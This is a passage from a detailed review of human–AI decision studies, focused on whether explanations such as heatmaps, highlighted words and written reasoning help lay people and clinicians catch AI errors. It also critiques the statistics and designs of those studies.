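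A path through a maze also lets the reader check the AI's answer, as does a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says where Einstein was born. Highlighted words in a film review don't, because the AI may highlight praise for the special effects and call the review positive even though the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible. Those words may well be what led to the AI's answer, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to find the mistake.

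Fok and Weld therefore consider verifiability more important than faithfulness, but only for individual decisions. An argument that the AI made up afterwards could still let someone check the answer, while a faithful list of a large model's weights would not. They accept that faithful explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

If people could verify every answer perfectly, they would accept the right ones and solve the remaining problems themselves. With q as the AI's accuracy and h as the person's accuracy alone, the result would be:

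accuracy = q + (1 − q) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, a person who scores 80% alone and can perfectly verify an AI's answers would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The beer reviews had only two possible answers, so perfect verification would have produced a score of 100%. People who saw highlights scored 88%.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's advice. They judged that five did, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such advantage. The remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, showed the advantage, but it was also present without explanations.

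This pattern is less conclusive than it looks. Fok and Weld judged whether explanations allowed verification in studies whose results were already public, and they had no independent measure of it. One of the five successes is a trivia experiment that Bansal and colleagues, a team that included Fok and Weld, had listed among studies where the AI would have done better alone. Another is the maze study, whose experiments had no separate group working without AI, so it is better evidence that explanations reduced overreliance than that people and the AI did better together than either alone.

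The maze experiments also show that an explanation can let people verify an answer and still not help them. Written directions allowed people to check the suggested exit, but following them took too much effort. Highlighted paths made checking easy in small mazes too, but people could already solve those quickly. These results fit Fok and Weld's account because it treats verification as a matter of degree. But predicting when an explanation will help would require measuring the effort it saves, for example by timing people as they check answers with and without it.

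The LSAT results suggest another condition, which is that an explanation for a wrong answer must have a fault people can easily see. The questions have logically correct answers, so a good argument could in principle verify one. But the researcher had written a supporting argument for every option and made the arguments similar in tone and length. A path to the wrong exit had to go through a wall, whereas an argument for a wrong LSAT answer had no fault that was as easy to see.

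### When people can't check the answer

Language models make this problem more common because they can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested such arguments on questions that participants would struggle to check. They showed each of 125 high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants judged whether each answer was right.

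The study had five arms of 25 people each. One arm saw only the model's answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
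| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues write that full reasoning and one-sided arguments increased it, but in their own figures false trust was highest without an explanation. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument made people accept wrong answers more often, by about 4 points.

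Arguments for and against lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points, the best result on this measure. But participants in each arm made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers in total, so differences of about 7 points between arms could easily arise by chance. The uncertainty is probably even larger because one person's judgments tend to be related. The 15-point rise in the acceptance of right answers with full reasoning is better supported, but the study is too small to rank the explanations reliably.

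The results broadly fit the verification argument. No explanation raised the share of correct judgments above 60.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Participants' helpfulness ratings were also a poor guide to whether an explanation improved their judgments. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding the AI 83% of the time, and the full reasoning only 56.5% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

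### When a few words can settle the answer

An experiment with radiology reports showed a clearer benefit. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people without formal medical training to read one sentence from a report and decide whether it described something normal or abnormal. Of these, 882 worked alone as a control group, 1,740 saw an AI prediction, and 1,680 saw both the prediction and the words that the AI associated with it. For a sentence that called the eardrum normal and the ear canal clear, those words were "normal" and "clear".

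The researchers collected the data in 2019 with two simple classifiers, which were 70% and 89% accurate. Three people read each sentence under each condition, and the analysis used their majority answer. Compared with predictions alone, explanations multiplied the odds that the majority was right by about 1.5 (95% confidence interval from just over 1 to 2.3). Multiplying the odds by 1.5 would, for example, raise accuracy from 80% to 86%.

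The benefit was largest for sentences that the control group had got wrong. For these sentences, explanations raised the accuracy of the majority answers from 76.4% to 88.9% when the AI was right, and from 25% to 50% when the AI was wrong too.

Genc and colleagues conclude that explanations help people reconsider their first impressions, but they didn't observe anyone changing their mind. They took the first impressions from the control group, not from the people who saw the explanations. They also report in the abstract that explanations helped more when the AI was confident, while their results table shows a clear effect at low confidence and almost none at high confidence.

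The verification argument is a simpler account. A reader can judge these explanations within seconds. The word "normal" clearly supports the answer "normal", and when wrong predictions came with words such as "left" or "canal" as signs of an abnormality, as they sometimes did, those words were obviously poor reasons. It is less clear whether this would work for longer passages, because one highlighted word can be misleading when another sentence qualifies it.

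### What meta-analyses find

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, especially in decision tasks. When people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, the combination did better than both. Explanations made no clear difference, but this finding comes from comparing different studies and doesn't measure what an explanation adds to a prediction.

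Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, measured this directly. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues had covered nine articles and found an overall benefit. Haag included 27 articles with 33 studies, all of which assigned separate groups of people to each condition. Effects are in standard deviations of people's scores:

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
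|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, compared with no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation, compared with prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is about 1 point. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each arm to detect that reliably, so it isn't surprising that smaller studies disagree.

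Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. In studies with a low risk of bias, the average effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. Excluding the high-risk studies lowered the overall effect to 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Haag compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples, and found that the type of explanation made no significant difference. The analysis doesn't cover written reasoning of the kind Palod and colleagues tested. It also averages over tasks, which could hide a large benefit in the few tasks where an explanation makes checking much easier.

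Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that results are also weak because participants rarely learn whether their answers were right. They reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included such feedback. Participants who got explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse with AI than the better of human or AI alone. Those who got both did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the true difference could easily be zero.

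This idea is promising, but the comparison is between different studies, as none of the papers varied feedback within an experiment. Only 24 of the results combined explanations with feedback. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and explanations still didn't help more than showing the AI's confidence, so feedback alone doesn't make an explanation useful.

### Stakes, payment and the AI's error rate

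Accepting the AI's answer without checking may be reasonable when little depends on it. Suppose a correct answer pays B, the AI is wrong a share e of the time, and checking always leads to the right answer. Checking then earns e × B more on average than accepting the AI's answer. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking is worth 10 cents when a correct answer pays 50 cents, but only 0.2 cents when it pays 1 cent. Hardly anyone would put in the effort of solving a large maze for 0.2 cents.

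Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these two payments with 114 people and found less overreliance with the larger one. Each person experienced both payments, which may have made the difference more noticeable. In most of their other experiments, participants got a flat $4 for about 20 minutes of work, so some of the overreliance was probably due to the payment.

The other researchers also tried to reward accuracy. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each review judged correctly, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. Because the AI scored 84%, nobody could earn the bonus just by following it. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgment. At that rate, the difference between their best and worst arms was worth about 13 cents per person, a weak incentive to study a long chemistry argument.

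The AI's error rate matters for the same reason. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, checking is worth only half a cent on average, even when a correct answer pays 50 cents. The AIs in these four studies were wrong between 11% and 50% of the time, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would catch rare mistakes.

The error rate also affects the measures. In the exam study, false trust was 47.3% without an explanation and 41.9% with the full reasoning, partly because half the answers were wrong by design. If only 20% had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, these figures would have been about 18% and 15%.

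People don't necessarily check AI advice more when the stakes are higher, because checking can also be a greater burden at work. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to look at explanations of predictions for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

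## Designing a diagnosis study with clinicians

Experiments with volunteers won't prove to clinicians that a tool works for people like them. A neurosurgeon who sees a heatmap covering only part of a tumour may ask why the rest is missing, while a volunteer would probably accept it. Mistakes also matter more in medicine, because a wrong diagnosis can delay treatment or lead to an unnecessary operation. Surgery, a biopsy or the course of the illness often confirms the diagnosis later, so researchers can check doctors' answers against it.

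A confirmed diagnosis establishes what condition the patient has, but not what information the model used. A diagnosis study can show whether an explanation is useful, but researchers need a separate test of whether it is faithful.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps both computationally and with clinicians. They trained a small network to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from MRI scans. Of the 16 heatmap methods they compared computationally, SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over many slightly altered copies of a scan, was the most faithful to this network. Then 35 neurosurgeons graded 25 scans as either glioblastoma, the most aggressive type, or a lower-grade tumour. Their average accuracy was 82.5% from the scans alone, 87.7% after they saw the AI's answer and 88.5% after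 they also saw the heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

### Written cases, images or live patients

Written cases are the cheapest option. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) gave eight physicians ten short reports about real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. They asked the physicians to decide whether each case was an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. Written cases suit this problem because the diagnosis depends largely on what patients and witnesses describe. But the physicians couldn't ask questions as they normally would, and they criticized the setup as unrealistic.

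Reading images is closer to some doctors' daily work, but it can leave out context. The neurosurgeons saw only the scans, not the patients' symptoms or history. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, gave 20 oncologists more context. Each saw clinical and blood data for ten lung-cancer patients, plus a CT image or tissue slide where available. They predicted whether immunotherapy would at least keep the cancer stable and how long each patient would live, rather than making a diagnosis.

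The studies had expert users, but none of their answers could affect a patient. Jin and colleagues compare their study to phase II of a drug trial. In their scheme, phase I tests the model alone, phase II tests doctors on simulated tasks, phase III is a larger randomized trial in actual care, and phase IV monitors the tool after its release.

Explanation studies rarely get past phase II. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and found that only four took place in live or nearly live care. Live care is the best place to learn whether busy doctors look at explanations at all, but researchers can hardly introduce AI errors there deliberately, and they may have to wait months for a confirmed diagnosis.

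### What counts as the right diagnosis

The reference standard is the diagnosis that researchers treat as true when they score the answers. For the gliomas it was the pathologists' finding, which is about as reliable as any standard available, but Jin and colleagues still question the label of one scan. The AI got only three scans wrong, including this one, so a third of its apparent errors come from a scan that was either mislabeled or misleading.

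Many studies rely on expert opinion to decide which diagnoses are correct. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies in which radiologists looked for cancer with and without AI. Twelve used the consensus of a group of experts, and one used the judgment of a single senior radiologist. If the experts look at the same images as the participants, the study measures how often participants agree with the experts, including when both make the same mistake.

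Such a standard can also make the cases easier. For *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had two specialists independently label photographs of eardrums, and kept only the photographs on which both agreed. The researchers didn't record how many they dropped, but the dropped photographs were probably the hardest. The same specialists also labelled the AI's training data, so when doctors scored higher with the AI's help, some of the improvement may have come from adopting the specialists' conventions.

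Following patients over time avoids this problem. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a study in the United States and Japan that counted a scan as positive if the patient had cancer within two years, though some of these cancers may not have been visible on the scan. Prelaj and colleagues also used patients' later outcomes as the standard. This standard is objective, but even an ideal doctor couldn't score 100%, because the available data don't fully determine how a patient will respond.

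### Difficult cases and common diseases

Explanations can't improve doctors' answers if the doctors already know the correct diagnosis. The epilepsy study left little room for improvement. All eight physicians agreed on the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases, which account for 64 of the 80 possible answers. In the two cases where the physicians felt least certain, everyone who gave an answer still agreed.

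Liedeker and colleagues asked the physicians to rate how comprehensible, plausible and complete the explanations were, but didn't ask for a second diagnosis after the explanations. The physicians rated short statements of the two most important features highest. However, when those features weren't on a list approved by medical experts, the researchers replaced them with less important ones that were. This probably made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, so the ratings are evidence about which wording doctors like, not about how well the original method works.

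The share of patients with each condition matters too. Of the 25 gliomas, 18 were glioblastomas, so a doctor who answered "glioblastoma" every time would have scored 72%. Jin and colleagues excluded anyone who scored 55% or less without help, to remove people who were guessing. This filter would remove most people who answered at random, but not someone who always chose the more common tumour.

The lung-cancer study has a more serious version of this problem. Immunotherapy controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients. The oncologists correctly predicted whether it would 57% of the time without the AI and 65% of the time with it, the same score they would have gotten by predicting success for everyone. With the AI, they recognized 87% of the successes, up from 72%, but the published figures imply that they recognized only about 24% of the failures, down from about 29%. Most of the improvement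 therefore came from predicting success more often. Doctors may reasonably worry more about withholding a treatment that would work than about giving one that wouldn't, but the rise in accuracy doesn't show that they got better at telling the two groups of patients apart.

Researchers often include a much higher proportion of scans showing disease than doctors would normally see, because otherwise each participant would have to read thousands of healthy scans. In the chest X-ray studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the share of positive images was 18% in one study and 70% in another. The proportion affects how trustworthy the AI seems. Suppose an AI detects 90% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. Its alarms are right 90% of the time if half of the people in the study have cancer, but only about 8% of the time if 1% do.

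Participants may also look harder for disease if they know it is common in the study. The lung-screening researchers told their readers that the set contained extra cancers, but not how many. Yi and colleagues left out completely normal ears, and most of the errors doctors made with the AI's help were diagnoses of one of the two main diseases in ears that had neither.

### How often the AI is wrong, and how

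Jin and colleagues chose scans on which the AI made about the same proportion of each kind of error as on their full test set. This is realistic, but it left only three wrong answers. The published counts of how often doctors and the AI agreed make it possible to separate the results:

| What the neurosurgeons had seen | Correct when the AI was right (670 judgments) | Correct when the AI was wrong (89 judgments) |
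|---|---|---|
| The scan | 86.0% | 56.2% |
| The scan and the AI's answer | 91.3% | 47.2% |
| The scan, the answer and the heatmap | 91.9% | 48.3% |

The AI's answer helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, while the heatmap made very little difference in either case. The last column is weak evidence about AI errors in general because all 89 judgments concern the same three scans.

Researchers who mainly want to study overreliance should include more AI errors than would occur naturally. This makes the AI look worse than it is, which is a reason to report results separately for right and wrong AI answers.

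Participants' expectations also matter. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, and the AI gave false alarms in ten of the cases. The researchers didn't tell the readers how the cases had been put together, and showed them five examples in which the AI was right, to build trust. This imitates the confidence doctors might develop in a good tool, but it may produce more overreliance than a neutral introduction would.

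The kind of error a tool makes can matter as much as the number of errors. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* compares two versions of a chest X-ray tool, one tuned to miss few abnormalities and the other to raise few false alarms. A doctor can check a false alarm by looking at the spot the tool marked. If the tool misses something, there is no mark to check, and a heatmap is unlikely to help. A study that includes only false alarms could therefore make explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

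Researchers can also give doctors a deliberately biased model, as in a trial covered in the next section. Such tests are uncommon. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly measured whether explanations made doctors more or less likely to accept wrong AI answers.

### Who takes part

Jin and colleagues contacted 236 eligible doctors, and 35 enrolled. Of these, 21 were residents, who were still in training, and 12 were attending neurosurgeons. The researchers also tried to recruit radiologists, who specialise in reading scans, but none enrolled. About two-thirds of the participants who answered a question about AI said they were interested in or excited about it. The doctors who declined may have been more sceptical.

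Doctors' experience can strongly affect a study's result. In the ear study, professors working without help identified the main disease correctly 78.7% of the time, senior residents 65.0%, and junior residents 54.4%. With the AI's answers, the professors gained 11 points and the junior residents 32. A study with mostly junior doctors could therefore find a large benefit that wouldn't exist for their supervisors. The doctors in the ear study saw no explanations, but the same problem would arise if they had.

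Researchers can report results for each level of experience, but they need enough doctors at each level. The study by Yi and colleagues included only three professors. The studies reviewed by Zhao and colleagues had between 2 and 18 readers, with a median of 5.5, so many of them were too small to show much about differences between groups.

### Separate groups or the same readers

The simplest way to isolate the effect of an explanation is to randomly assign doctors to see the AI's answer with or without it. Each doctor sees only one condition, so their experience of one can't influence their judgment in the other. But doctors' scores vary so much that the study needs many doctors. With AI help, the neurosurgeons' scores had a standard deviation of about 7 points. The heatmap appeared to change scores by 0.8 points, and researchers would need more than 1,200 doctors in each group to have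 an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

A study needs far fewer doctors if each one works under every condition, because each doctor's judgments can then be compared with their own. Jin and colleagues had every neurosurgeon judge each scan three times in a row, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with the heatmap. Only 13 of 759 judgments changed after the heatmap appeared, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse.

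The researchers warn that anchoring could explain this result, since the neurosurgeons had already committed to an answer twice. The result is good evidence that a heatmap adds little for a doctor who has already considered the AI's answer, but weaker evidence about a doctor who sees the answer and heatmap together. The researchers had also used a six-person pilot to choose a sample size for detecting the effect of the AI's answer, and hadn't planned the study to detect the much smaller effect that a heatmap might add.

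The published averages also give every doctor equal weight, including six who stopped early, three of them after only two scans. If every judgment counts equally, the AI's answer added 3.7 points instead of 5.2, and the heatmap added 0.7.

To reduce anchoring, researchers can wait until doctors have forgotten the cases before showing them again. Most of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed had an interval of between one week and six months, while four had none and let participants revise their answers immediately. Yi and colleagues waited three months, but all of their doctors worked without the AI first, so practice could still explain some of the improvement.

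The results also show how inconsistent doctors can be. After the interval, doctors changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of these cases the AI had agreed with the original diagnosis, so its advice can't have caused the change. Similar inconsistency presumably corrected some mistakes too, and those corrections would be counted as a benefit of the AI.

A crossover design controls better for the effects of practice. In the lung-screening study, each reader interpreted half of the cases with the AI and half without, then switched the halves a month later. To test explanations this way, researchers would compare the AI's answer alone with the answer plus an explanation.

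Prelaj and colleagues had oncologists work alone first, then gave them the model's predictions and SHAP explanations together. The oncologists never received the predictions without the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations contributed anything.

### How much 200 answers are worth

The 20 oncologists gave 200 predictions about treatment response in each phase. These are not 200 independent pieces of evidence, because a cautious doctor tends to be cautious with every patient. The design effect measures how much this matters:

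design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per doctor, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same doctor. If ρ is 0, the answers are independent, and if it is 1, each doctor's answers after the first are redundant.

With ten answers per doctor and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 200 answers give about as much information as 200/1.9 = 105 independent ones. Confidence intervals should be about 38% wider than if all 200 were independent, since the square root of 1.9 is 1.38.

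Adding doctors usually helps more than adding cases. If the 20 oncologists had judged 100 patients each, their 2,000 answers would be worth about 183 independent ones. Forty oncologists judging ten patients each would give only 400 answers, but these would be worth about 211. With a ρ of 0.1, one doctor's answers can't provide more information about doctors in general than ten independent answers would, however many cases that doctor judges.

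In a before-and-after study, the relevant ρ is the correlation between changes in the same doctor's answers, which may be higher or lower than the correlation between the answers themselves. Prelaj and colleagues tested the changes as if they were independent, and the rise in accuracy was narrowly significant (p = 0.043). With a ρ of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.14. The true ρ could be smaller, but a result this close to the threshold needs an analysis that accounts for ρ.

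Answers about the same patient are also related, because one misleading scan can lead many doctors to make mistakes. The design effect above ignores this dependence. In the lung-cancer study, two oncologists judged each patient, so the 200 answers covered only 100 patients. The neurosurgeons all read the same 25 scans. Jin and colleagues compared one overall score per doctor, which accounts for the dependence within doctors but not for the shared scans. Their result may therefore hold for other neurosurgeons reading these scans, but not for a different set of scans. Yi and colleagues accounted for repeated images but not for repeated doctors. A statistical model can include both kinds of dependence, and should if the researchers want to generalize to new doctors and new patients.

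### How many studies are at low risk of bias

Ud Din and colleagues rated only 8 of their 51 studies (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. They used a standard checklist whose five criteria depend on the type of study. To be rated low risk, a study had to meet at least four criteria and include at least 20 clinicians. Studies with 10 to 19 clinicians could be rated moderate risk at best, and those with fewer than 10 were automatically rated high risk.

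The reviewers admit that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. A small sample makes a result imprecise, which isn't the same as biased, so the 16% partly reflects how hard it is to recruit doctors. Under this rule, the epilepsy study would be rated high risk because it had only eight physicians, whatever its other qualities. The lung-cancer study would meet the size requirement, even though it couldn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

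A low-risk rating also doesn't mean that a study tested whether explanations improve diagnosis. One of the eight surveyed the opinions of 97 clinicians, and another had 118 participants who were not medical experts. The neurosurgeon study is also among the eight. Ud Din and colleagues list it as a positive result for explanations because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those 6 points came before the neurosurgeons saw a heatmap.

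## What diagnosis studies have found

The neurosurgeons who graded gliomas benefited mainly from the AI's answer, not from the heatmap. Most studies with other clinicians found the same, although three found a significant benefit from explanations.

### Biased advice for hospital clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help users deal with a model's errors, an idea found in recent regulatory guidance. Their 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital patients in 13 US states. They read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient's lungs suddenly stop working well enough. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia,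 heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) had caused it.

Participants diagnosed two cases without AI, to measure how well they did alone. Another six cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see only the predictions and 226 to see an explanation as well. The explanations were heatmaps over the X-ray, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist, so a clinician could be partly right about a patient.

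| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions and heatmaps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions and heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The AI and the heatmaps together produced the 4.4-point gain. The heatmaps account for 1.5 points of it, but the two intervals overlap so much that those 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

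Heatmaps reduced the damage from the biased model by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. This is a little too strong, since the interval ranges from some further harm to a recovery of almost two-thirds of the loss. But clinicians who saw biased predictions with heatmaps still did clearly worse than clinicians without AI, so heatmaps were not an adequate safeguard. Heatmaps also rarely led people to reject a flawed model in studies with planted shortcuts outside the clinic.

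Based on these figures, the harm from the biased model would cancel out the benefit of the AI without heatmaps if that model supplied about 20% of the predictions, or 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3). With heatmaps, the share would be about 33%, or 4.4/(4.4 + 9.1). Both shares are rough because they are calculated from rough estimates.

These results compare biased models with standard ones, and either kind can be right about some patients and wrong about others. The figures therefore don't directly show how heatmaps affected people's responses to wrong answers.

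### Heatmaps that point to a lesion

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found a larger benefit on a narrower task. They asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion, which only seven did. Every radiologist saw a score from the AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a radiologist's accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on X-rays without them. A radiologist therefore can't do well by always answering "no lesion". Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from X-rays without lesions. The averages imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of these with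 heatmaps and 68% without.

Heatmaps led radiologists to follow more of the AI's right answers (82.1%, up from 72.4%) but overrule fewer of its wrong ones (50.8%, down from 57.7%). Judging by its published accuracy, the AI was wrong on only about five of the 50 X-rays, so the figures for wrong answers are uncertain. If they are accurate, the break-even formula from the section on choosing a task gives 6.9/(9.7 + 6.9), meaning heatmaps would help whenever the AI was right more than about 42% of the time.

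The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 48 factory workers, who checked pictures of circuit boards for defects. Heatmaps raised the share of wrong AI answers that the workers overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%. This may be because a worker who looks at the highlighted spot can usually see whether a component is missing, while a faint shadow on an X-ray stays ambiguous. That would fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify. But the researchers didn't test this, and the factory AI was also more accurate.

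Researchers compared highlighting with prototypes by having 220 US physicians read eight chest X-rays each, with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the important area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the condition that the AI had supposedly identified. When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they diagnosed 23.6% and 26.1% correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also spent less time on the advice when it came with boxes.

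Radiologists made both the advice and the explanations by hand, and nobody saw the advice without an explanation. The experiment therefore suggests that boxes are a better format than typical examples for right answers, but it does not show whether either is better than no explanation.

### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

A heatmap highlights an area of an image without showing a doctor what the AI found there. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this with a network that detects features dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a mole. The system diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if it detects at least two features of melanoma. Its explanation names the features and outlines them on the image.

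In one study, 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in three phases. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with the diagnosis and an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The third phase also showed clinicians the AI's confidence for the first time, so even a significant increase could not have been attributed to the explanation alone.

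Explanations had a much clearer effect on attitudes. Clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions rose by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, so a hospital that judged the tool by its doctors' trust would have concluded that the explanations worked well. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often. When the AI was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although this increase could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points).

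A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a significant improvement. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation added (p = 0.013). The 2.8-point gain is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

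The researchers suggest that the newer study may have succeeded because the AI was more accurate and showed only the explanation it was most confident in, and because participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence after each image. These reasons are plausible, but neither study varied any of these factors.

The two studies' gains may differ only by chance. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.9 points for the older result and 1.1 for the newer one. The gains differ by 1.9 points, and that difference has a standard error of about 1.4, so the studies are compatible with the same small benefit.

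The order of the phases is a bigger concern. In the follow-up, dermatologists saw the same images in the same sequence in both phases, at least two weeks apart, and always saw the explanations in the second phase. The researchers cite evidence that radiologists rarely remember individual images, and think the same is likely true of dermatologists. But people can get better at a task without remembering specific images. A group that saw the AI's diagnosis without explanations in both phases would have shown how much practice contributed.

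The follow-up also used eye tracking. The dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points per image when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, both without explanations (19.6 compared with 14.2) and with them (22.7 compared with 16.7). Disagreement apparently made them look harder, even without explanations. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases.

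### Recognizing syndromes from faces

Some genetic syndromes affect the shape of the face, and specialists can use photographs to narrow down the diagnosis. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), 31 medical geneticists classified each of 18 photographs as one of five syndromes or "unaffected". They answered once without help and again after seeing an AI's probability for each option. Thirteen also saw a heatmap and scores for the importance of the eyes, nose and mouth.

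The researchers deliberately chose photographs so that the AI was wrong about a third of them. For each photograph, they counted a change from wrong to right as +1, a change from right to wrong as −1, and everything else as 0. The averages, as percentage points, were:

| | AI's answer only (18 people) | AI's answer and explanation (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | +5.6 | +3.1 |
| AI right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
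| AI wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| Obvious features | +13.6 | +14.4 |
| Subtle features | −2.3 | −8.3 |

Explanations didn't significantly improve diagnoses, and the best estimate is that they made the AI's right answers slightly less helpful. Wrong answers harmed diagnoses about as much with an explanation as without one. But one group had only 13 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

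Explanations may have affected people's confidence more than their choice of diagnosis. On a five-point scale, confidence fell by 0.15 points after a wrong AI answer with an explanation and by 0.06 without one. Sümer and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations made people more critical. But the difference is small compared with its margin of error, and people who became less confident didn't avoid more mistakes.

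People can miss a useful clue in a heatmap. One photograph showed a patient with Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave an 89.5% probability to a different condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic appearance in Kabuki syndrome. An expert on the research team thought many clinicians might not know this, so the highlighting may have distracted them instead of pointing them to the right diagnosis.

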